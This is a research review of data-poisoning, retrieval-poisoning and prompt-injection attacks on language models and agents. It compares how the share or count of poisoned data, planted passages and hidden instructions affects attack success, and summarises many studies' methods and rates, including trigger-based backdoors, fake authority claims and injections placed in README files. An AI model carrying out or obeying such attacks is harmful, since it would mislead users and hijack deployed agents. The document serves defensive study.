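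The experiments support several of its predictions. Removing the names from every example eliminated the effect, since there was no trigger left to learn. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions also eliminated it, as the formula predicts when q is zero. Measurements of the model's internal state also fit the predictions. After training on poison alone, it shifted slightly towards German for every name. After training on the mixture, it shifted strongly for the trigger name and hardly at all for the others.

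The formula fits other results less well. When the total is fixed and the clean task matches closely, it predicts the strongest effect at a poisoned share of one half, but the effect peaked at about a third. It also predicts that poisoned data alone will never work, yet a 4-billion-parameter model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

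How thinly the poisoned examples were spread across batches also seemed to matter when there were few of them. With 100,000 clean lists, the 8-billion-parameter model began to learn the backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists but did not learn it at 400. When Clarke and colleagues kept 500 poisoned lists and raised the clean ones from 25,000 to 200,000, the backdoor's best success rates in each run fell from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. With 200,000 clean lists, there was only one poisoned list for every three batches. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor still worked when there were 400,000 clean ones.

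With smaller batches, the model also failed to learn from 500 poisoned lists, even though it took more training steps. By contrast, spreading poisoned examples across more steps helped backdoors form in Souly and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of German, which training steps on clean data can outweigh, while a poisoned example that contains the target behaviour gives a much stronger signal.

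### Damage to ordinary performance

Poisoned data can also make a model worse at predicting clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned conversations. These contained a trigger followed by gibberish or French, much like the poison in backdoor experiments. The researchers measured perplexity on clean text but did not test whether the trigger worked, so their results concern degradation, not redirection.

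The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of tokens and C and a are constants fitted to the data. If a were 2, for example, halving the share would cut the increase to a quarter. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and both a and C changed with model size and during training, so a curve fitted to one small model can't predict the increase for a much larger one.

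A smooth model of learning would give an exponent of a = 2. A small share ε of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. If the clean model was at the lowest point of its loss, the surface there is flat, so moving a short distance raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that exponents between whole numbers require something less smooth, and suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible.

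Halder and colleagues built a simple regression model in which each training example carries information about one feature. When there are few clean examples per feature, a poisoned example can dominate what the model learns about its feature, and the poisoned share determines how many features are affected. When every feature has many clean examples, each feature also gets some poisoned ones, but averaging weakens their effect. In a typical case, cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold when clean examples are scarce and a hundredfold when they are plentiful. Extending this result to language models requires further assumptions that the researchers have not established.

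In the same training set, the number of poisoned documents might therefore determine whether a model learns to write gibberish after a trigger, while their share determines how much its ordinary writing worsens. But share and count rose together within each of Halder and colleagues' models, so the power law they found would look much the same if the count were the cause.

### Does the clean data answer the same question?

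The most promising explanation for the conflicting results is the difference between a behaviour tied to a trigger and a broad disposition. If an adversary wants a model to favour one company in every answer, each ordinary answer in the training data that treats companies fairly contradicts the poison. But if the adversary wants this only after an unusual phrase, those answers don't contradict the poison, because the phrase doesn't come before them.

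Clarke and colleagues came close to directly testing whether the share of poisoned data matters. They fine-tuned a model on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, for example by endorsing harmful actions. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions and answers to the training data lowered the rate to 3% to 6%, about the same as the original model's. They then repeated the training with the same amount of clean data, but added a trigger to the risky examples. This time, 49% to 54% of answers were misaligned when the trigger was present, and 3% to 5% when it was absent.

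Diluting the risky examples removed the model's broad tendency to give misaligned answers, but not its tendency to give them when triggered. The comparison is flawed because the trigger was a system instruction that called the assistant malicious, which could encourage bad answers on its own. A meaningless tag also triggered misaligned answers about 40% of the time, but those runs used 6,000 risky examples instead of 1,500.

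The share of poisoned data also mattered in other experiments on dispositions without a trigger. Clarke and colleagues report that Schrodi and others found subliminal learning almost stopped when a quarter of the data came from a model without the trait. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a subtle shift in a model's preferences depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number.

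This pattern fits both Kearns and Li's balancing argument, where honest and hostile examples conflict, and Manoj and Blum's theorem, where clean data never use the trigger's feature. It may therefore be most useful to measure the amount of poisoned training data against only the clean examples that bear on what the adversary wants to change, which could be a small fraction of the whole set.

However, the number of poisoned examples needed is not always constant, even with a trigger. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments on number lists, which all used a trigger, clean data could strengthen or weaken the backdoor, depending on how many lists were poisoned and what the clean data contained.

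### Harder behaviours and later training

Hu and Hu's results, like the 750-conversation minimum in *SilentCall*, suggest that harder behaviours need more poisoned data. The command was a fixed string that a model could memorise, so the difficult part was probably applying a fact learned from technical prose to an agent's actions, which used a format that never appeared in the poisoned documents.

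Even if a harder behaviour takes more poisoned examples to teach, the requirement may still be a fixed number rather than a share of the data. To show that difficulty makes the share matter, an experimenter would have to keep the number of poisoned examples of a hard behaviour fixed and find that adding clean data stops the attack. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the training data of models that write out their reasoning, and the attack's success rate rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned. But in a training set of a given size, raising the poisoned share also raises the number of poisoned examples, so this result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

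Poisoned examples also vary in their effect. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on particular tasks, ten poisoned examples were roughly twice as effective when each mentioned the adversary's chosen subject five times instead of once. An adversary who can't add more examples may be able to strengthen the attack by mentioning the subject more often in each one. A developer who counts poisoned documents could underestimate such an attack.

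Later training could explain why small doses failed for Hu and Hu but worked for Souly and colleagues, who tested for gibberish straight after pretraining. In Hu and Hu's largest models, the final two stages of clean training reduced the attack's success only slightly. With the planted trigger, success fell from 13.1% after training on example answers to 10.5% at the end. With the natural trigger, it stayed above 90% throughout.

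The effect of the earlier stage, training on example answers, is harder to judge. Before it, the models had not learned the conversation format and rarely wrote the command even when heavily poisoned. This training made strong backdoors visible, but it may also have erased weak ones that no test could have detected beforehand. Fine-tuning copies of one lightly poisoned model on different amounts of clean data would help show whether it did.

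### Larger models

Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples, which would offset dilution in experiments that scale up models and data together. There is good evidence that they are often more vulnerable at the same dose. Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. The paper's 2024 version compared models at the same poisoning rate and found one probable exception, Google's Gemma-2 family, in which larger models seemed less vulnerable. Hu and Hu's natural trigger followed the usual pattern. On the same amount of clean and poisoned text, its average success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

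Model size remains a serious possible explanation for the pretraining results, but it can't explain everything. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model of fixed size, the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant.

At the scale of today's leading models, poisoning 0.1% of ten trillion tokens would take about 50 million documents of the length Hu and Hu used for their agent backdoor. If such a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, about 500,000 might be enough, and a larger model might need fewer. To find out which matters more, researchers could keep the model and the poisoned documents fixed, vary the amount of web text mixed with them, and repeat each run with several seeds.

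## Experiments with planted documents in search and memory

An adversary who cannot reach a model's training data may still be able to add documents to a collection that the model searches. Because the search returns only a few documents, someone who wrote two millionths of the collection may have written nearly everything the model reads about a question. In experiments since 2024, the number of hostile passages that reach the model, compared with honest passages that answer the same question, has been a better predictor of an attack's success than the adversary's share of the collection, which has been a poor one.

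### How a search fills the context

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred tokens long. An encoder, usually a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software scores each passage T against the question Q:

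score(Q, T) = f_Q(Q) · f_T(T)

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The software puts the k highest-scoring passages (often k = 5) into the model's context, and the model answers from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some systems match keywords instead of vectors, or combine the two.

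Adding passages about other subjects does not push a planted passage out of the results, because each passage's score depends only on its own text and the question.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested this on three public collections of questions and passages. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection, chose a wrong answer to each question, and had a language model write five short texts supporting it. In the main version of the attack, the adversary knew the exact wording of the question but could not see the collection or try out the search or the model that answered the questions.

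| Source of questions | Passages in the collection | Adversary's share of the collection | Hostile share of the five retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.0002% | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.0001% | 100% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.00006% | 89% | 91% |
| Natural Questions, searching all of Wikipedia | 21,015,324 | 0.00002% | 95% | 95% |

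In the first row, five planted texts make up 0.00019% of the collection, but on average 4.8 of the five passages that the search passed to the model were planted. The search thus multiplied the adversary's share by about 500,000. The collection held 50 planted texts at a time because Zou and colleagues attacked ten questions together, but the other 45 concerned different questions.

These success rates are for PaLM 2, a Google model released in 2023. A program counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. When the researchers checked the first row by hand, they found a success rate of 98%.

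### Selected, then believed

A planted text works only if the search retrieves it and the model then bases its answer on it. Zou and colleagues ran controls that met only one of these conditions. When the planted texts only repeated the question, they filled all five places in the search results, but the model gave the adversary's answer just 3% of the time. Strings of characters optimised to make a model give a certain answer were never retrieved, and the model gave that answer 2% of the time.

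Some false statements meet both conditions without any added text to make them match the question. Planted texts that only stated the wrong answer took 99% of the places on HotpotQA and succeeded every time. On Natural Questions, they took 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time.

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studied only selection, using two smaller scientific collections. Five planted documents, 0.10% to 0.14% of each collection, lowered a standard score for search quality from 0.465 to 0.183 in one and from 0.267 to 0.160 in the other. With keyword search, nearly all of the drop came from the part of each planted document that resembled the question, and almost none came from the false content.

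Planted texts can contain false evidence, instructions, or both. Zou and colleagues compared planted false statements with planted commands for the model to give the wrong answer. On HotpotQA, where the search retrieved both kinds almost every time, the commands succeeded 93% of the time and the false statements 99%. A filter that looks for commands would therefore miss the false statements, which worked at least as well.

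An adversary must plant separate texts for each question it targets. On Natural Questions, the planted texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a simple one-document attack that fails even on a closely related question. At five texts per question, an adversary would need 50,000 texts to control the answers to 10,000 questions, but a company that wants to change the answer to one question about its product needs very few.

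### How many of the retrieved passages are hostile

Zou and colleagues also kept the context at five passages and varied how many were malicious. The rest were benign passages that the search had found.

| Hostile passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

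The first hostile passage does the most, and there is no jump when hostile passages become the majority. Averaged over the three collections, the success rates are close to what a weighted vote would give if each hostile passage counted three times as much as an honest one:

success = 3h / (3h + c)

where h is the number of hostile passages and c the number of honest ones. The formula gives 43%, 67%, 82%, 92% and 100%, and the averages were 49%, 68%, 82%, 90% and just under 100%. It has the same form as the softmax calculation for attention, in which hostile tokens can outweigh honest ones, but with only five points the match may be partly luck.

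The rates for one hostile passage are probably too high. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) repeated the attack on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. With one planted text, the wrong answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies on HotpotQA and 64 of 100 on Natural Questions. But when a second model judged whether each reply endorsed the wrong answer, the counts fell to 35 and 42. A model that has read conflicting passages may mention the false answer only to reject it. The hand check in the original study would not have revealed this problem, because nearly every passage retrieved in that test was hostile.

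Dahal and Xiong also measured how often the adversary's answer appeared without an attack. On HotpotQA, it appeared in 17 of 100 replies. One planted text raised the rate by 43 percentage points to 60%, and five raised it by 79 points to 96%.

They then took the successful five-text attacks and gave the model one planted text at a time. In all 96 cases on HotpotQA, and 91 of 92 on Natural Questions, at least one of the texts was enough on its own. These rates are higher than the 60% success rate for a single text, but each question now had up to five texts to try. They also did not replace the hostile passages they removed, so the remaining one competed with few or no honest passages.

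Filling the context with hostile passages also hid the attack from two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the search scores. On HotpotQA, they caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted text, but none of the 96 that used five. A planted text's unusually high score stands out among four honest passages, but not when the other four are planted too.

### When honest passages disagree

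*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about British building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The experiment planted one, three or five passages for each of 150 questions and left the honest passages in the search results. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained the false value and left out the correct one.

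Averaged over the two halves of the test, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with one planted passage, 16% with three and 24% with five. The assistant cited the single planted passage every time, so better retrieval can't explain the rise. With five passages instead of one, the planted share of the cited references rose from about 22% to 42%. The success rate also nearly doubled, so it followed that share more closely than the number of passages, although the rate with three passages was lower than the share alone would suggest.

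The honest passages protected against redirection better than against degradation. With five planted passages, about 61% of replies lacked the correct value, two and a half times as many as gave the false value in its place. An adversary could therefore have kept builders from finding the right figure much more often than it could have gotten them to use a particular wrong one.

A planted document can also be written as an update, which explains why it disagrees with the honest passages. In three further cases, He planted a fake notice that a 2026 amendment had changed a rule. All 18 replies repeated the false value as current. Many also gave the correct value but described it as the old requirement, so the strict test counted no successes. A builder who followed those replies would still have used the wrong number. Three cases are too few to give a general success rate, but they show that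 adding honest passages may not help if the hostile one gives a reason to disregard them.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same general idea with a single planted document per question. Across three sets of questions and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. But the main tests searched very small collections. The one for Natural Questions held 100 planted documents, one for each question, and only 115 to 127 honest passages. Few honest passages could have competed for the five places, so these rates are weak evidence of how the attack would do in a search over millions of documents.

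### Which denominator predicts success

The share of the collection an adversary controls is a poor predictor of whether the attack succeeds. When Zou and colleagues ran the same Natural Questions attack on a collection eight times larger, its success rate fell only from 97% to 95%. A larger collection protects against the attack when it contains more good answers to the question, rather than through size alone.

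The number of hostile passages in the context isn't enough to predict an attack's success either. On HotpotQA, five planted texts succeeded 99% of the time when the search retrieved five passages, but 41% of the time when it retrieved 50. One hostile passage out of five succeeded 54% of the time, more often than five out of 50. The drop from 99% to 41% is one of the clearest cases of honest material diluting an attack, because the number of hostile texts stayed the same. The drop was still much less than proportional, since a tenfold cut in the hostile share reduced success by a factor of about 2.4.

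The weighted vote would have predicted 25% for five hostile passages among 50. One likely reason the attack did better is that most of the extra passages were barely relevant to the question. A passage ranked fortieth is often about something else, so it does not contradict the false answer. If so, the hostile passages should be counted as a share of only the retrieved passages that address the question, which may be just two or three. Similarly, clean examples in training data weaken poison mainly when they contradict it.

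An experiment could test this by keeping the hostile passages fixed and adding either passages that state the correct answer or irrelevant passages of the same length. It could also vary the rest of the agent's context, such as earlier messages and tool results, which these question-answering tests mostly left out.

Retrieving more passages also makes it more likely that a planted one is included. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared 432 combinations of settings and found that retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a planted one by about 9 percentage points. The longer list makes an attack possible when the planted text ranks fourth, but only adds competition when it already ranks first.

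### Stronger models, relevance checks and repeated searches

A larger model did not resist these attacks any better. Dahal and Xiong compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one of 70 billion parameters on HotpotQA. With no attack, the larger model gave the adversary's answer in 8 replies out of 100 instead of 17. With one planted text the counts were 57 and 60, and with five they were 95 and 96, so the attack raised the larger model's rate by more. A model can reasonably believe a document over its own memory when the user has asked it to answer from documents, and a more capable model can't necessarily tell which documents are false. Pereira and colleagues found a major difference between two more recent models, so training may matter more than size. Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current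 agents.

Some systems check retrieved passages for relevance before using them. Zou and colleagues tested two of these systems, and the attack still succeeded on 77% and 78% of the questions in Natural Questions, down from 97%. The planted texts are relevant because the adversary wrote them for the question being asked, so a relevance check can't do much about them. A reranker, which rescores the results of a first search for relevance, could even move them up the list.

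Searching several times in different words makes the attack somewhat less successful. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the questions before searching, the attack's success rate fell by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the collection. They also attacked an agent that wrote its own queries and could search repeatedly before it answered. The attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO, compared with over 90% for a single search. The agent's queries probably matched the planted texts less closely and retrieved more genuine passages, though the experiment did not separate these effects.

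Repeated searches of one collection are not independent if the adversary can write to that collection. Pereira and colleagues tested using a second copy of the collection as a separate source. When the copy was clean, the planted passage dropped by about 1.7 places in the ranking. When they poisoned the copy as well, the benefit almost disappeared. An agent would make the same mistake if it treated five websites repeating one press release as independent sources. Other systems answer from each passage separately and combine the answers, which can make it possible to prove that a few hostile passages will not change the result.

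### Planting records in an agent's memory

An agent with long-term memory searches its own records in much the same way. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test suite for attacks on memory, describes the cycle with two steps:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t), and then M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

At the start of session t, the retrieval step ρ uses the user's request x_t to pick records c_t from memory M_{t−1}. After the session, the update step U uses τ_t, the full record of what the agent read and did, to add to the memory, which becomes M_t. If the agent opened a hostile web page, τ_t includes that page, and some of its text may end up in M_t. The adversary doesn't need to alter the memory software, the user's requests or anything the agent reads later.

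Planted text can redirect an agent through its memory only if the agent stores the text, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Published success rates often cover only one or two of these steps. Chu reports that an attack called MINJA got its text into memory 98.2% of the time by sending the agent only ordinary queries. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent later did what the adversary wanted.

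In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) skipped the first condition by writing records directly into the memory or document collection of three agents. Each planted record was an example of a past task with a harmful action, such as stopping a car suddenly or deleting a patient's data. The attack also used a trigger, a few words that had to appear in the user's request. The researchers chose words that moved the vector of any request containing them away from those of ordinary requests and close to those of the planted records. They needed the encoder's parameters to choose these words, although the triggers often worked on other encoders too.

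| Agent | Records in the collection | Planted | Share | Retrieval success | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 78–84% | 55–60% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 58–67% | 59–73% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 97–100% | 54–69% |

The ranges cover two language models and two types of encoder. On average, retrieval succeeded 81% of the time and the harmful outcome followed in 63% of tests. The attack success rate of over 80% in the paper's summary is the retrieval figure. The summary also lists the planted share as below 0.1%, but two records out of 700 is nearly 0.3%. With a single planted record, retrieval still succeeded 62% of the time on average.

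The 63% should be compared with a baseline, because some of the harmful outcomes seem to have had other causes. With Llama 3 as its main model, the health-records agent reached the harmful outcome in 66% and 69% of tests, but it took the planned action only 22% and 8% of the time when it had retrieved the planted records.

These planted records work for any request that contains the trigger, so the adversary doesn't need a new set for each question. But the adversary must both write to the agent's memory and get the trigger into the user's own words. An outsider who can only publish a web page can do neither. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found no earlier work that tested the more realistic route, in which an up-to-date agent saves hostile text from a tool's output by itself. The amount of text an outsider needs to get through all three stages is therefore much less certain than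 the amount needed to mislead a single search.

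## Experiments with instructions hidden in an agent's context

Planted documents usually mislead a model with false evidence, but they can also contain commands for an agent to carry out. One short passage can be enough, even in a document of many thousands of words. In controlled tests, adding ordinary text barely weakened such attacks. Success depended much more on the command's wording, the model's training, and the type of file or page containing the command. Longer contexts weakened some defences, so adding honest text sometimes helped the adversary.

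### How a model comes to obey text it was only meant to read

A model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it has to infer which sentences are instructions. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, looked for signs of this inference in the activations of small open models. They wrote 1,440 prompts containing simple commands, such as adding two numbers. The user asked the model to carry out the command in half of the prompts, and to summarize a note containing it in the other half. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier on the models' activations, to distinguish the two cases.

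The models' activations distinguished commands the model was meant to carry out from commands it was only meant to read. The strictest test checked whether the probe had only learned to spot quotation marks or some other feature of the format. It reversed the link between format and role, so that a format typical of orders in the training prompts was typical of notes in the test prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly about 92% of the time in both a Qwen model and a Llama model. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, was right 51% of the time, which is about chance.

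That information doesn't necessarily control what a model does. Yu and colleagues paired requests that needed a weather tool with requests that needed a calculator. Within each pair, they copied activations from one run into the other, but only the component along the direction that separates orders from notes. In layers 8 to 16 of the Qwen model, this never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs, while copying the rest of the activations changed it in only 4% to 7%. But both requests in each pair were genuine orders, so this direction seems to encode more than the difference between orders and notes.

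They also studied attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplace tasks for agents. They estimated how the activations of hijacked agents differed from those of agents that had resisted, then removed this difference at one place in the context while an agent worked. With no edit, attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded in 84% of 96 runs. Success fell to 28% when they edited the activations at the injected text, and to 31% when they edited those at the last token before the agent's next action. The same edit at a random position left success at 83%. Results were similar for a Llama agent. These results suggest that an injection's influence is not spread evenly through the context.

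These tests don't establish that agents obey injections because they mistake notes for orders. In another set of attacks, run through a simulated Slack workspace, editing along the direction that separates orders from notes left the success rate near its original 35%, while editing along a direction estimated from hijacked Slack runs lowered it to 21%. Yu and colleagues also caution that an edit can change a decision without revealing how the unedited model reaches it. An edit at a single position can also lose its effect. In runs with three or more steps, attacks succeeded 39% of the time after an edit at layer 20 but 84% after one at layer 24, possibly because the injected text stays in the context, where later layers can draw on it again.

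### One passage in a long document

Many tests of prompt injection use short inputs, in which the hostile text is a large share of the whole. In one set of tasks in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), a typical injection has 18 words and the whole input about 84, so the adversary controls around a fifth of it. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. A model had to review a scientific paper, screen a résumé, review a code change, or summarise an email thread and draft a reply. Each task had 100 artificial documents, and each document under attack contained one injected passage. The model read everything at once and had no tools, so the experiment tested a component of an agent, not a complete agent.

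Five of the attacks were common tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or claiming that its task was already complete. The sixth was an appeal to authority. In the paper reviews, for example, it was a fake message from the conference's organisers, saying that they had decided to accept the paper and wanted a matching score. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

| Task | Adversary's goal | No attack | Five common attacks | Claim of authority |
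|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | A score of 8 or 9 out of 9 | 1% | 58–60% | 79% |
| Résumé screening | Candidate judged qualified | 5% | 18–29% | 98% |
| Email summary | Summary includes a chosen link | 0% | 0–2% | 68% |
| Code review | Change approved | 27% | 30–41% | 86% |

The baseline matters most for code review, where GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the changes without any attack. The common attacks raised that rate by 3 to 14 percentage points, while the claim of authority raised it by 59.

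The attacks differed in length and content as well as wording. For paper reviews, the plainest injection has 11 words and the claim of authority has about 131, or roughly 0.15% and 1.7% of a 10,000-token paper. The longer text also states the demanded score three times and praises the paper, so it supplies false evidence as well as a command. In the email task, a model might include a link from an apparently official notice simply because a good summary would mention it. The experiment shows that a very small passage can redirect a model, but it can't show which feature made the longer one so effective.

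Newer models were not reliably safer. Averaged over the four tasks, the claim of authority succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, down from about 83% on GPT-4.1, but 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. With no attack, the two newer models produced the adversary's outcome 8% and 10% of the time. The attack also worked on real documents, although less consistently. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it succeeded every time with papers, emails and code changes but only 42% of the time with résumés.

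### Longer contexts weaken some defences

Liu and colleagues also tested defences. Telling the model to ignore hostile text, marking where the document began and ended, and repeating the user's request after the document all left the average attack success rate at 96% or more. PromptLocate, which tries to find and delete injected passages, lowered the average to 45%. MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of the Llama model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, lowered it to 78%.

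On three older benchmarks with short inputs, attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 78% in the long-context tests. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks differed too. The older benchmarks ask a model to answer a short question or call a tool, while the long-context tests ask it to judge a résumé, and a model may be easier to sway when asked for an opinion. The attack may also have differed. Liu and colleagues write that they used the same one throughout, but their long-context figures match those for the claim of authority, which the older benchmarks don't normally include.

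A separate test used almost the same task and the same papers, model and attack, but supplied either the abstract alone, the abstract with two other sections, or the full paper.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The figures in the last row are identical to the averages over all four tasks, so they may not describe papers alone. The separate results for paper reviews are 100% with no defence, 56% with PromptLocate and 100% with MetaSecAlign 8B. With either set of figures, both defences became much weaker as the paper got longer, but the size of the change is uncertain.

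The column with no defence gives the most direct evidence on the adversary's share. If an abstract has 200 words, a 131-word passage makes up about 40% of the input, compared with under 2% for a full paper. Yet attacks succeeded at least as often in full papers as in abstracts. With either of the two defences, they succeeded more often in full papers, perhaps because a hostile passage is easier to notice when there is little else to read.

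A second controlled test used questions with short factual answers. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) started with 694 short contexts, in a format that typically runs 100 to 300 words, and used a language model to expand the text on either side of the sentence containing the answer. The new contexts averaged 4,032 words, so the adversary's share of the text fell roughly tenfold or more while the questions and answers stayed the same. The table gives the average success of five attacks in short and long contexts.

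| Model | No defence | Warning before the text | User's request repeated after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 87% → 87% | 90% → 85% | 62% → 52% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 70% → 76% | 43% → 81% | 29% → 25% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 76% → 73% | 71% → 71% | 33% → 28% |

With no defence, the attack's success rate differed by at most about five percentage points between short and long contexts, and not always in the same direction. As Phan and colleagues point out, the warning became much less effective in long contexts on the larger Llama model. On the other two models it barely worked even in short contexts, so there was little protection to lose. Repeating the user's request after the text worked slightly better in long contexts than in short ones. This suggests that the distance between the defender's words and the model's answer may matter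 more than the total length. Lengthening the text moves the warning at the start thousands of words away from the answer but leaves the repeated request next to it.

These results resemble those from poisoned training data, where clean examples weakened an attack mainly if they contradicted it. Several thousand words of encyclopaedia text give an agent no reason to refuse a hostile command. The user's request and any warning can give it one, but extra text can weaken their influence as well as the command's.

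### Where the instruction appears

Moving the injected passage within a document had a modest effect in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. In code reviews by the Llama model, the attack's success rate rose from 53% when the passage was on the first line to 87% when it was on the last. In email threads it rose from 62% to 70%, but with 100 documents that difference could be due to chance. In résumés it was 100% at every position. The positions also differed in more than their place in the document. In the email task, for example, the middle position was inside an attachment, while the other two were in the messages.

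An agent working on a real task opens many files and applications, and which one contains the hidden instruction can matter more than where the instruction appears within it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed identical instructions in 36 kinds of location, including code files, calendars, reviews and chat messages. They built 30 long tasks in which an agent visited several locations, and for most results they counted only the runs in which the agent had read the instruction.

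In software projects, an agent based on GPT-5.4 followed instructions in README and to-do files 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in code or data files. An instruction to carry out reconnaissance succeeded 86% of the time in a README file, 61% in a to-do list, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file. README files normally contain instructions for developers, so an instruction there may seem to the agent like part of its task. File length had at most a weak effect, which was not statistically significant.

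The best location also depended on the adversary's goal and on the agent. The GPT-5.4 agent never followed an instruction to delete files, wherever the instruction appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of its runs, so instructions hidden there would rarely reach it. Position within a file mattered less. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 51% of the time with the instruction at the end of the file and 40% with it at the start, but attacks on GPT-5.4 in coding tasks succeeded about 13% of the time in both positions.

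Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write injections for attacking GPT-4o. They tested the injections in locations the model chose and in locations from a fixed ranking based on earlier results. The fixed ranking did better in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 48 percentage points. A well-worded instruction can therefore lose much of its effect if the adversary puts it in the wrong place.

An instruction's location can also change how much authority it carries with the model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that draft industrial compliance documents. Injections succeeded 57% of the time inside the source document and 73% when appended to the prompt. Appending to the prompt requires access that an outsider usually lacks. It also changes the instruction's position and apparent source, so either could explain the difference.

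### How far into a run the agent meets it

When an agent uses several tools, the adversary may control only the second or third result. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested this on a GPT-4o-mini agent in 20 scenarios, such as looking up meetings or summarising a financial report. In each scenario, the agent would normally use three tools in sequence, and the injected instruction appeared in the output of one of them. An attack succeeded if the agent used a tool with the adversary's chosen target, such as an email address.

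| Tool output with the instruction | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the decline came from agents that never saw the instruction. They often had enough information after one tool call and answered the user without making another. The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence about longer tasks, because no scenario needed a fourth or fifth tool.

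Among the runs that reached the instruction, the share that followed it also fell, from 12 of 18 at the first tool to 2 of 7 at the third. Rashidi suggests that earlier untampered tool results may establish the task more firmly and make an unrelated command easier to ignore. But with only seven runs at the third tool, the difference could easily be chance. The mix of scenarios that reached a third tool also differed from the mix that reached the first.

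Guo and colleagues avoided the exposure problem by counting only agents that read the instruction. In 1,440 tests, they varied the order in which an agent visited four workplace applications, and the attack success rate changed little with how late the agent read the instruction. Attacks on these tasks typically succeeded only a few percent of the time, so a moderate effect of depth would have been hard to detect. For now, the best-supported reason to expect fewer successes deep in a run is that agents often stop before reaching an instruction placed there.

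### Longer and repeated instructions

None of these experiments changed only the length of the hostile text or only the number of copies. LongPIBench comes closest for length. Its five common attacks on paper reviews range from 11 to 20 words, and each succeeded 58% to 60% of the time on GPT-4.1. The 131-word passage succeeded more often, but it also made a different argument. A fair test of length would express the same request and reasons in 20, 50 and 200 words.

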